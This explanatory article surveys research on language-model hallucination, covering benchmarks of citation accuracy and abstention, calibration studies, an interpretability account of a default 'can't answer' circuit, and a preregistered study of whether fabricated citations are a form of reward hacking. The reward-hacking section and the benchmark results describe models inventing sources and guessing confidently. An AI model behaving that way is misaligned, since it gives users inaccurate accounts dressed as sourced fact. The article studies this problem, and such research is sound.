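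Web search has nearly closed the gaps in knowledge on short factual questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search correctly answered 95.1% of the questions in the original SimpleQA, and about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are thought to be wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as a reason for building a harder test.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. After each answer, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, for three rounds in all. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge then samples claims from each response, fetches the cited sources, including the full text of PDFs where it can, and checks whether each source exists as described and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

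The reported rate is the share of checked claims that fail. For programming, where models rarely cite sources, it is the share of responses that contain an invented package, function or argument. Neither rate is comparable with the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. The test also fails true claims that have the wrong source, which makes it stricter in one respect. The judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

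Without search, larger models did better. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models came in the same order. Newer models also did better than older ones. For the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search, the percentages were:

| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
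|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Web search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by just under a third for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on law, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it on programming.

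On the research questions, web search reduced faulty references proportionally more than unsupported claims. The share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. One of the judge's examples is a claim that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but it requires answers that do not change over time.

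Part of the cause was that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links their searches returned. A model could therefore find the right paper and still have to guess at its contents. Claude more often cited encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, which probably explains much of the gap between them.

On tasks that required citations, models hallucinated more in long conversations, because their earlier mistakes become part of their input. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers.

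A model can still make errors when it has every document it needs. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (McGuire, 2026) tested three AI tools against a published review of a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. The tools received all 102 articles that the review had covered. They correctly identified all 18 articles that discussed the pattern at length, but they also wrongly put between 40% and 79% of the 84 articles that mentioned it only in passing into that group.

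Two experts then judged the tools' summaries without knowing which tool had written each one. They found the summaries largely accurate, but some contained unsupported claims, misquotations and exaggerations of how far researchers agreed. These are mostly errors in representing a source, so search and supplied documents change the typical error from inventing facts to misreporting them.

### Forecasts that the problem would soon end

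In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. That year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected that within a year and a half to two years the problem would be much improved and people would no longer be talking about it.

Suleyman's forecast did not come true on time. In September 2025, OpenAI still called hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models". Two months later, only three of the 36 models in the first AA-Omniscience results gave more right answers than wrong. In December, no model reached 70% overall on Google DeepMind's benchmarks, which also test search, image reading and faithfulness to documents.

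Altman correctly predicted that models would improve a great deal, but the subject did not go away as he expected. Both forecasts were too early, and some of the largest gains came after their deadlines. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience roughly doubled between November 2025 and December 2026. Anyone who had dismissed the trend in 2023 would still have been wrong about invented references.

### Questions that no amount of capability answers

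OpenAI gives a different reason for doubting that accuracy will ever reach 100%. Some questions have no answer that a model could find, whatever its size and however well it searches or reasons. For example, nobody knows the exact date of Dante's birth. Historians put it around 1265, partly because of hints in the *Divine Comedy*. A better model can report that estimate and explain its basis, but it can't give the exact date unless someone discovers a record of it. Models also can't find out about most private events, because nobody writes them down, and a model without search lacks information about events after its training data ended.

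Other questions leave out information needed to answer them. "What does PGGB stand for?" has no single answer until the user explains where the letters came from. The software that writes questions for AA-Omniscience checks for this problem. It changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a certain price because the wording was ambiguous.

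That makes for a fair test of knowledge, but real users don't edit their questions this way. A model could score 100% on such a benchmark and still answer an ambiguous question by silently picking one meaning when it should have asked which one the user meant.

A question can also rest on a false premise, such as a request for the findings of a paper that nobody wrote. A model with more knowledge of the field is more likely to detect the false premise. But the right response is to reject the premise, and a model that always tries to provide what the user asked for will invent the findings.

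Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, some about made-up artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more often on the made-up items and hallucinated more often on the real ones. The researchers think this is probably because made-up titles don't appear in the training data, while obscure ones appear just enough to make a guess worthwhile. If so, training on more text will turn some unknown facts into partly known ones, which are the facts models are most likely to guess.

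## Whether larger models guess less when they do not know

A larger model can answer more questions correctly, so it has less need to guess. It might still guess just as often on the questions it cannot answer. The hallucination rate measures how often it does so, because it covers only the questions that a model fails to get right. If larger models were better at identifying the questions they cannot answer, their hallucination rates would fall as their accuracy rose.

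### How AA-Omniscience invites a model to abstain

AA-Omniscience reports hallucination rates for dozens of models, including the leading commercial ones. Jackson and colleagues chose its six domains partly because these account for 44% of US wages. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team tested them on models from several laboratories to make sure they were hard enough.

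The prompt tells models to give only the answer, and adds that saying "I don't know" or asking for more context is better than getting the answer wrong. The grader is also lenient towards hedged guesses. One of its sample questions is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. If a model says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader counts the question as not attempted. Even so, most of the first 36 models seldom abstained. One attempted only 42% of the questions, and all the others attempted at least 65%.

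In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original version with v1.1, as described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The new set has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. The firm dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already made public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It also changed the grading model and warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

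### Accuracy rises with size, but the hallucination rate does not

Size is public only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Jackson and colleagues found that the larger of these models were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. In their launch article, they cite Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model with 405 billion parameters. It had a higher net score than the larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate, 51%, was among the lowest.

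Later models fit the same pattern. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) again reported a strong relationship between size and accuracy in open-weight models. That month *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, collected hallucination rates from the firm's results. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a rate of 94%, while GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, had 28%. The post suggests that training on large amounts of factual text teaches a model to always give an answer. Comparing two models from different companies can't establish that, since they differ in much more than size, but it shows that a model can be very large and still almost never abstain.

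As of December 2026, the models with the lowest rates on the current version of the test include both highly capable models and a very small one. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have rates of 4% and are among Google's most capable. Next on Artificial Analysis' list, at 8%, is LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, fewer than a hundredth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the older version, at 1%.

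A model that knows very little can keep its rate of guessing close to zero by declining nearly every question, without having to tell the questions it can answer from those it can't. A low rate is therefore no great achievement for such a model, but the small models do show that a model doesn't have to be very large or very intelligent to abstain.

### The same number of errors from very different models

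The last two columns give each model's wrong-answer share and net score, calculated from its published accuracy and hallucination rate using the identity from the first section. All four models took the original version of the test. The published figures for the two Fable models come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
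| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43.4 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 both answered 22% of questions incorrectly, but for different reasons. Haiku declined to answer most of the questions it did not know. Fable 5 was far more likely to guess when it did not know, but there were far fewer such questions, and it gave four times as many correct answers as Haiku.

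Haiku also had a better net score than GPT-5, although GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly. That ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of the test might deduct half a point for an error instead of a full point. Haiku would then score about 5 and GPT-5 about 14.

A model can gain knowledge without improving its net score if it also gives more wrong answers. Fable 5.1 answered 1.8% more of the questions correctly than Fable 5 did, but it also answered 1.8% more of them incorrectly, so its net score was the same. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of all the questions.

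On the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, but it gives at least three times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Argon, which is considerably less accurate. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and about 12% wrongly. Argon answers less than about 4% wrongly, because its hallucination rate is 4% and its share of wrong answers can't exceed that rate. Its accuracy is at most about 65%, because its net score, which is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, can't be higher than 64, the lowest of the top three scores, all held by settings of Fable 5.2.

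Fable 5.2's three settings differ in how much the model reasons before it answers. Going from the lowest setting to the highest raises accuracy from 77% to 79%, but the hallucination rate stays a little under 60%. With more reasoning, the model gets a few more answers right, but it isn't noticeably more likely to abstain when it fails to find one.

### When a new model replaces an old one

Google's Gemini models first became more accurate without guessing any less, and then almost stopped guessing when they did not know. Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. About a year later, Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%. The questions had changed in between, but Fable 5.2 had a rate of about 57% on the new set, which suggests that the new questions alone do not make models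 abstain.

By contrast, the rate rose in Anthropic's Opus models. Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 36% in the June blog post. Its more capable successor, Claude Opus 5, reached 50% because it answered more often when it was unsure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

A steady effect of capability can't explain changes this large and irregular. They suggest that something in how companies train their models strongly influences the rate, but they don't show what it is. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose the size of these models or the details of their training, so a new version may differ from the old one in its parameters, data, post-training and instructions at once. If a company made a model larger and also began to reward abstention, an outsider would see only the combined result.

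The published figures also don't always describe a single model. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with a fallback that sends safety-flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and about 8% of tasks across its whole set of tests used it. The reported rate for a model can also change. The blog post gives Fable 5 a rate of 48% in June, while Artificial Analysis gave it 63.6% in September, before the new questions were added. These problems make a ten-point difference between two models weak evidence, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of eighty points.

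### Models whose size is known

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models, 15 of which have public sizes, ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Its software picks a random Wikidata entry, such as a person, a business or a painting, and prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, the facts are his occupation, place of birth and children. Unlike the prompt in AA-Omniscience, this one doesn't mention that the model can say it doesn't know. The test therefore shows what a model does by default when asked about something it may never have encountered.

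The software first sorts responses by whether the model abstained, described roughly the right thing, or described something else. It separates the last two groups by comparing each response with a reference description, using similarity of meaning and shared words. This agreed with human judgement 79% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The three facts are then checked only in responses that describe roughly the right thing.

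Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described the right thing in 38.8% of their responses, so by this measure they knew the same amount. Llama abstained in about half of its other responses, while Gemma hardly ever abstained. As a result, Llama described the wrong thing in 30.00% of all its responses and Gemma in 58.67%.

Robertson and colleagues call these two figures hallucination rates, but they are shares of all responses. A closer equivalent to the rate on AA-Omniscience is the number of responses about the wrong thing divided by those plus the abstentions. That gives 30.00/61.2, or 49%, for Llama and 58.67/61.2, or 96%, for Gemma. The same calculation works for every model in the study:

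| | Parameters (billions) | Right thing | Abstained | Wrong thing | Wrong as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 39% | 31% | 30% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 39% | 3% | 59% | 96% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 20 | 22% | 56% | 22% | 28% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 120 | 47% | 39% | 14% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra | 253 | 55% | 20% | 24% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 | 55% | 38% | 7% | 15% |
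| DeepSeek-V3 | 685 | 70% | 6% | 24% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 685 | 72% | 2% | 26% | 93% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1,000 | 76% | 1% | 24% | 98% |

Larger models mostly give a higher share of responses about the right thing, but the share of failures in which a model invents something, shown in the last column, doesn't follow size. Kimi-K2 is the largest model and recognised the most subjects, but when it failed, it invented something 98% of the time, slightly more often than the tiny Gemma.

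The table contains a second pair of models with equal knowledge. Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra by compressing Llama-3.1-405B and training it further. Both described the right thing 55% of the time, but Nvidia's version was more than three times as likely to make something up when it failed. Either the compression or the further training could be responsible, and the test can't show which.

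Comparing models from the same family comes closest to testing size alone, because one developer probably trained them in much the same way. The results are mixed. GPT-oss-120b has six times as many parameters as GPT-oss-20b and recognised twice as many subjects, but the two were equally likely to guess. Llama-3.1-405B guessed much less than Llama-3.1-8B. Among the commercial models, the smaller GPT-5-mini invented something in 7% of its failures, compared with 42% for GPT-5. Size may help in some families, but not reliably, and the differences between developers are much larger.

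OpenAI's models in the same study also changed sharply from one generation to the next. GPT-4.1 made something up in 97% of its failures, compared with 42% for GPT-5. The share of responses about the right thing fell much less, from 89% to 83%. Because that share fell, some of GPT-5's additional abstentions may have replaced descriptions that GPT-4.1 got right.

GPT-5 did much worse on AA-Omniscience, where its rate was 81% even though the prompt invited it to abstain. An unfamiliar name, as in the first test, gives a model a fairly clear sign that it lacks information, but a question about a familiar subject, such as the year a known company made a certain change, gives a weaker one. Robertson and colleagues found the same weakness when models had information about the right subject but filled in a detail they lacked. In about 40% of the responses they checked from the more capable models,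 exactly one of the three facts was wrong.

### Earlier studies of size and abstention

Well before these tests, researchers had doubted that scale would improve honesty. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. One asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The largest models in the families they tested were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models are better at imitating their training text, including the false beliefs in it.

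That result concerns false statements that a model has learned, so it provides little evidence about what models do when they lack knowledge. The models were also base models or had only light post-training. But the result did show early on that getting better at predicting text does not always make a model more truthful.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested the models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The newer models were correct more often, but they tended to give plausible wrong answers to hard questions that the older models had often avoided. Many of the newer models were larger and had also undergone more post-training. Developers at the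 time were training models to be helpful, and a model that learns to attempt every request will also attempt the ones it can't fulfil.

In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether models abstain, as they should, when a question has no known answer, leaves out necessary information or rests on a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on.

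DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are consistent with that finding. They have the same number of parameters, but DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length. In *KGHaluBench*, R1 abstained in 2% of its responses and V3 in 6%. But the history doesn't show that more capable models must guess more. The Gemini 4 models can also reason, and they have the lowest rates on AA-Omniscience.

### Is the hallucination rate unfair to models that know more?

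A defender of scale can object that the hallucination rates of stronger and weaker models might not be comparable. The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so each model is measured on a different set. A more knowledgeable model answers the easy questions correctly, which leaves only the hardest ones in its set.

An invented example shows that the objection is partly right. Suppose two models follow the same sensible rule of answering when they are more likely to be right than wrong and abstaining otherwise. Each is certain to be right on some questions, has a 60% chance of being right on 20 others, and has little chance on the rest. The only difference is that the second model is certain to be right on more questions.

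| Out of 100 questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sure of the answer | 30 | 70 |
| 60% likely to be right | 20 | 20 |
| No idea | 50 | 10 |
| Correct answers | 42 | 82 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 8 |
| Abstentions | 50 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 8/58 = 14% | 8/18 = 44% |

The stronger model's rate is three times as high, although it is no more likely to guess. It has learned the answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, so the same eight errors make up a larger part of its failures. A rise in the hallucination rate therefore doesn't prove that a model has become less cautious. The wrong-answer share is a useful check because it stays at 8% in this example. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, that share rose from 22.0% to 23.8%, so added knowledge can't fully explain the change there.

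The objection also doesn't explain the largest differences. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, another open-weight model in *KGHaluBench*, recognised similar shares of subjects, 72% and 69%. When they failed, R1 made something up 93% of the time and GLM-4.5 44%. The pairs with equal knowledge differ just as much. Since the subjects were random and the models knew about the same amount, the questions they failed should have been about equally hard for both.

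A net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. A model that judged its chances correctly and answered only above that level would on average give more right answers than wrong ones, however hard the questions were. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, 33 of the 36 models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so they were guessing when they should have abstained or overestimating their chances.

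The way the questions were chosen weakens this argument somewhat. Suppose a model is 60% sure of each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. If the test makers then drop 300 of the correctly answered questions as too easy, the model has 300 right answers and 400 wrong ones, and looks overconfident even though its 60% estimate was accurate. Jackson and colleagues did select for difficulty, so some of the negative scores may exaggerate how badly the models judged themselves. The hallucination rate doesn't have this particular flaw, because removing questions a model answers correctly leaves its failures unchanged.

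The objection does not apply to questions that nobody can answer, since these are the same for every model, however much it knows. *AbstentionBench* uses mostly such questions, and model size made little difference there too.

The objection matters most for the models at the top of the table. Fable 5.2 fails on about a third as many questions as Claude 4.1 Opus did, so its rate is calculated from a small set of hard questions. Its somewhat higher rate is therefore not good evidence that it is worse at recognising what it does not know.

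## Whether a model can tell that it does not know

Rewarding a model for abstaining is useful only if something in the model differs between the questions it would get right and those it would get wrong. Guesser, the invented model from the first section, answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it abstained on half of them at random, it would give 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its net score would fall from 20 to 10. If it could identify the 40 questions it would get wrong and abstain only on those, it would score 60.

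A confidence signal therefore needs both calibration and discrimination, which is giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but her AUROC is 0.5 because rainy and dry days get the same number.

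If a model is overconfident but tends to give right answers higher confidence scores than wrong ones, a developer can compensate by raising the score required for the model to answer. This doesn't work if right and wrong answers get the same scores, because no cut-off can separate them.

### Where a signal could come from

The most direct signal is the probability the model gives its answer. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question anyone with access to these numbers can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Open questions are harder because the probability of an answer is split among its possible wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A low probability for one wording may mean only that there were many ways to phrase the answer.

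Measuring confidence by the agreement between repeated answers avoids this problem. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same question can vary. A researcher can ask the question many times and group the replies by meaning. If 35 of 50 replies mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. The chatbot that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would have shown very low agreement. But a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time, which makes high agreement misleading.

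Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes between reading a question and producing a word. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the answer will be right, or search for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Some of these signals exist before the model has written anything, so they could affect whether it answers.

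### Early measurements at Anthropic

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all the tests used base models. On multiple-choice questions, the largest model was well calibrated, and calibration improved with size.

This result depended on the question format. When the team replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing answers was evidently easier for the models than recognising that all of them were wrong, and abstaining requires something closer to the second task.

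The team then had the models judge their own answers to open questions. After answering, a model received the question again with its answer and had to choose between "True" and "False". The probability of "True", called P(True), served as its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. Adding 20 worked examples improved it, as did showing the model five of its own attempts at the question on short-answer tasks. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

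Another experiment measured the model's confidence before it answered. For each question, the team sampled 30 answers and counted how many were right. They then trained an additional output on the model to predict that fraction from the question alone, and called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". The table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC, a measure of how well P(IK) separated questions the model usually got right from the rest.

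| | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing stories | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

When models were trained on trivia alone, their P(IK) estimates were still somewhat predictive of whether they could answer questions in quite different tasks, and this transfer improved with model size. But the estimates were often poorly calibrated on the new tasks. A model that can tell which trivia questions it can answer may therefore need separate training to do the same for code.

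P(IK) might also reflect only how hard a question is for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so P(IK) was at least partly specific to the model.

### What post-training does to confidence

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly examined a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. It appeared badly overconfident, but flattening its probabilities by raising a setting called temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. Each probability p becomes p^(1/2.5), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1, so probabilities of 99% and 1% become about 86% and 14%. The order of the options stays the same, so the training had exaggerated the model's confidence without erasing the information in it.

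OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, mentioned in the second section, show a similar loss of calibration. The entry *GPT-4 (OpenAI)* on Calibration Ledger, a website that collects calibration measurements, calls this a rare case of a developer acknowledging the problem in a leading model.

GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of answers with a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the test covered only multiple-choice questions.

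Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) later took a much larger set of measurements in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, with more than 650 experiments on open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, including SimpleQA.

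Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. The more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

The explanation extends the second section's argument about δ, that pretraining should remove a mismatch between confidence and accuracy because correcting it lowers the loss. But the model writes one token at a time, so it has to adjust the first token before the rest of the answer exists. The correction is therefore easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone.

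Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to make that prediction. Models whose add-on learned the task easily were also better calibrated. This suggests that information about likely disagreement is already available when a model starts to answer, so a developer might not need to sample 50 replies to decide when the model should abstain.

The theory gives no reason to expect a model to be calibrated after training on an objective other than cross-entropy loss. Results from three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fit this theory. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences between responses was much less so.

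Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration on mathematics problems, since a model can't predict its final answer before working it out. Base models became underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was lower than its accuracy.

Models can also state their confidence in words, but they can understate or overstate it. The AI data company Scale tested four OpenAI reasoning models on the same kind of school mathematics. o3 was right 96.7% of the time, but its average confidence was only 84%. o1 and o3-mini were about as accurate, but their average confidence was 100%, so they must have been just as certain about nearly all the answers that were marked wrong. Some of those answers were in fact right and had been graded incorrectly.

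### A circuit that declines by default

These measurements show that there is information about a model's likely success. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses such information. The researchers identified features inside the model, traced how they influence one another, and checked the result by strengthening or suppressing some of them.

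One of their questions was which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is not a known athlete, and the model declined to answer. The process has roughly these steps:

1. Any question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards saying that it lacks the information. Declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen that push.
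3. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" and "known entity" features instead. These suppress the "can't answer" features.
4. With the default switched off, other features that link Jordan with basketball determine the reply.

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes expressed uncertainty.

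The default comes from fine-tuning. The same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" when the prompt was plain text rather than a chat question.

The circuit can also misfire without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's. That was enough to suppress the default, and the model produced a plausible title. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model declined to answer. Without any interference, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

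In this case the signal showed that the name was familiar, but not whether the model knew the particular fact. The same weakness could explain why models in HalluHard's short-question test abstained more often on made-up papers than on real but obscure ones.

The evidence comes from a few short prompts and one model. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Contrary to expectation, activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Jordan was not enough to make the model decline.

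### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

A model that invents a paper might be unable to recall a real one. Training might also have taught it that answers with sources earn more reward, whether or not the sources exist. That would be reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations. He registered his predictions and analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine, and fell into three equal groups:

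- Known-real questions ask for well-known works or cases.
- Obscure-but-real questions ask for works that exist but have only 2 to 49 citations.
- Unanswerable questions ask for works that do not exist.

The questions about obscure but real papers were the most important group. A model is unlikely to recall an obscure paper and can't recall a non-existent one, so if inability alone explained fabrication, the model should respond similarly to both. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on the obscure-but-real questions, where he expected the incentive to fabricate to be strongest.

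He tested three series of open-weight models, with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters, at four stages: the base model, after fine-tuning on examples, after preference training, and the final release. Each of the 12 models answered every question under four prompts. These were a neutral prompt, a request for at least two citations, a statement that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and a request for a longer answer with no mention of sources. Software looked up the 40,840 resulting citations in databases, and a language model with web search checked the unconfirmed ones.

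The main prediction, that fabrication would rise more steeply on obscure-but-real questions than on known-real ones, failed. The estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage on obscure-but-real questions, but it rose about as steeply on known-real ones. At first this null result meant little, because the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more models raised that chance to 83%, but the experiment still found no effect, and the estimate was now slightly in the opposite direction.

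Most of the increase appeared after fine-tuning on examples, before any preference training or reinforcement learning. Base models seldom cited anything, so their low figure is not evidence of caution. Only 5% of responses from the 13-billion-parameter base model contained a citation, compared with 76% from its final version.

Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. These are the estimated shares of responses with at least one fabricated citation:

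| | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for a longer answer raised the share for post-trained models only to about 45%, so length doesn't explain the increase. The result for post-trained models barely changed when Naboulsi added the three other models. The fall among base models did not extend to the added base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which fabricated more when asked for citations, as the post-trained models did.

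Prompting the models to prefer uncertainty to error also reduced the share of responses with any citation, from 68% under the neutral prompt to 32% across all 12 models.

Naboulsi also tested whether a crude reward would favour this behaviour. He trained a simple program to choose between responses by the surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It chose the post-trained model's response over the base model's in 86% of pairs. This preference almost vanished when both responses had the same number of citations, so the program was rewarding the number of citations rather than convincing detail.

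In the last experiment, Naboulsi looked for a sign of fabrication inside Tülu-3-8B, one of the post-trained models. A probe trained on general true and false statements separated them well, with an AUROC of 0.947, but scored 0.434 on citations, no better than chance. A probe trained on citations scored 0.886 on citations from other questions. Question difficulty didn't explain the citation probe's score, since a probe for difficulty scored only 0.522. Naboulsi had planned to run the experiment on a 70-billion-parameter model but lacked the computing power, so the prediction for that model remains untested.

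His answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven". The results would look the same if post-trained models simply followed instructions more readily. A model that tries to supply sources it can't recall will invent them, even if training never rewarded invention. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could decide between the two explanations.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. Naboulsi labelled all the human-checked citations himself, and in one sample of these, the automatic checks caught 78% of the fabrications. He also corrected the checking procedure after finding that the databases had wrongly confirmed some citations. Under the original procedure, asking for citations raised fabrication in post-trained models from 32% to 57%, which is still a large increase but smaller than under the corrected procedure. He tested no commercial models, and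 the newest of those rarely invent references.

### Does the architecture rule out knowing what is missing?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that no reward can solve hallucination, because a transformer has no way to detect when it should abstain. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models.

They argue that a transformer learns to represent relations between words, not things in the world. Training places "Socrates" near "Plato" and "Athens" because the words occur together. When a question concerns something the training text covers thinly, the model finds only weak patterns. It can't tell whether they are weak because the fact is rare or because there is no fact, and since it must produce some continuation, it produces plausible text. In their view, "I don't know" is one more learned phrase, which appears in contexts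 similar to those where it appeared before. Rewards can make the phrase more common, but they can't give the model a way to decide when it is warranted.

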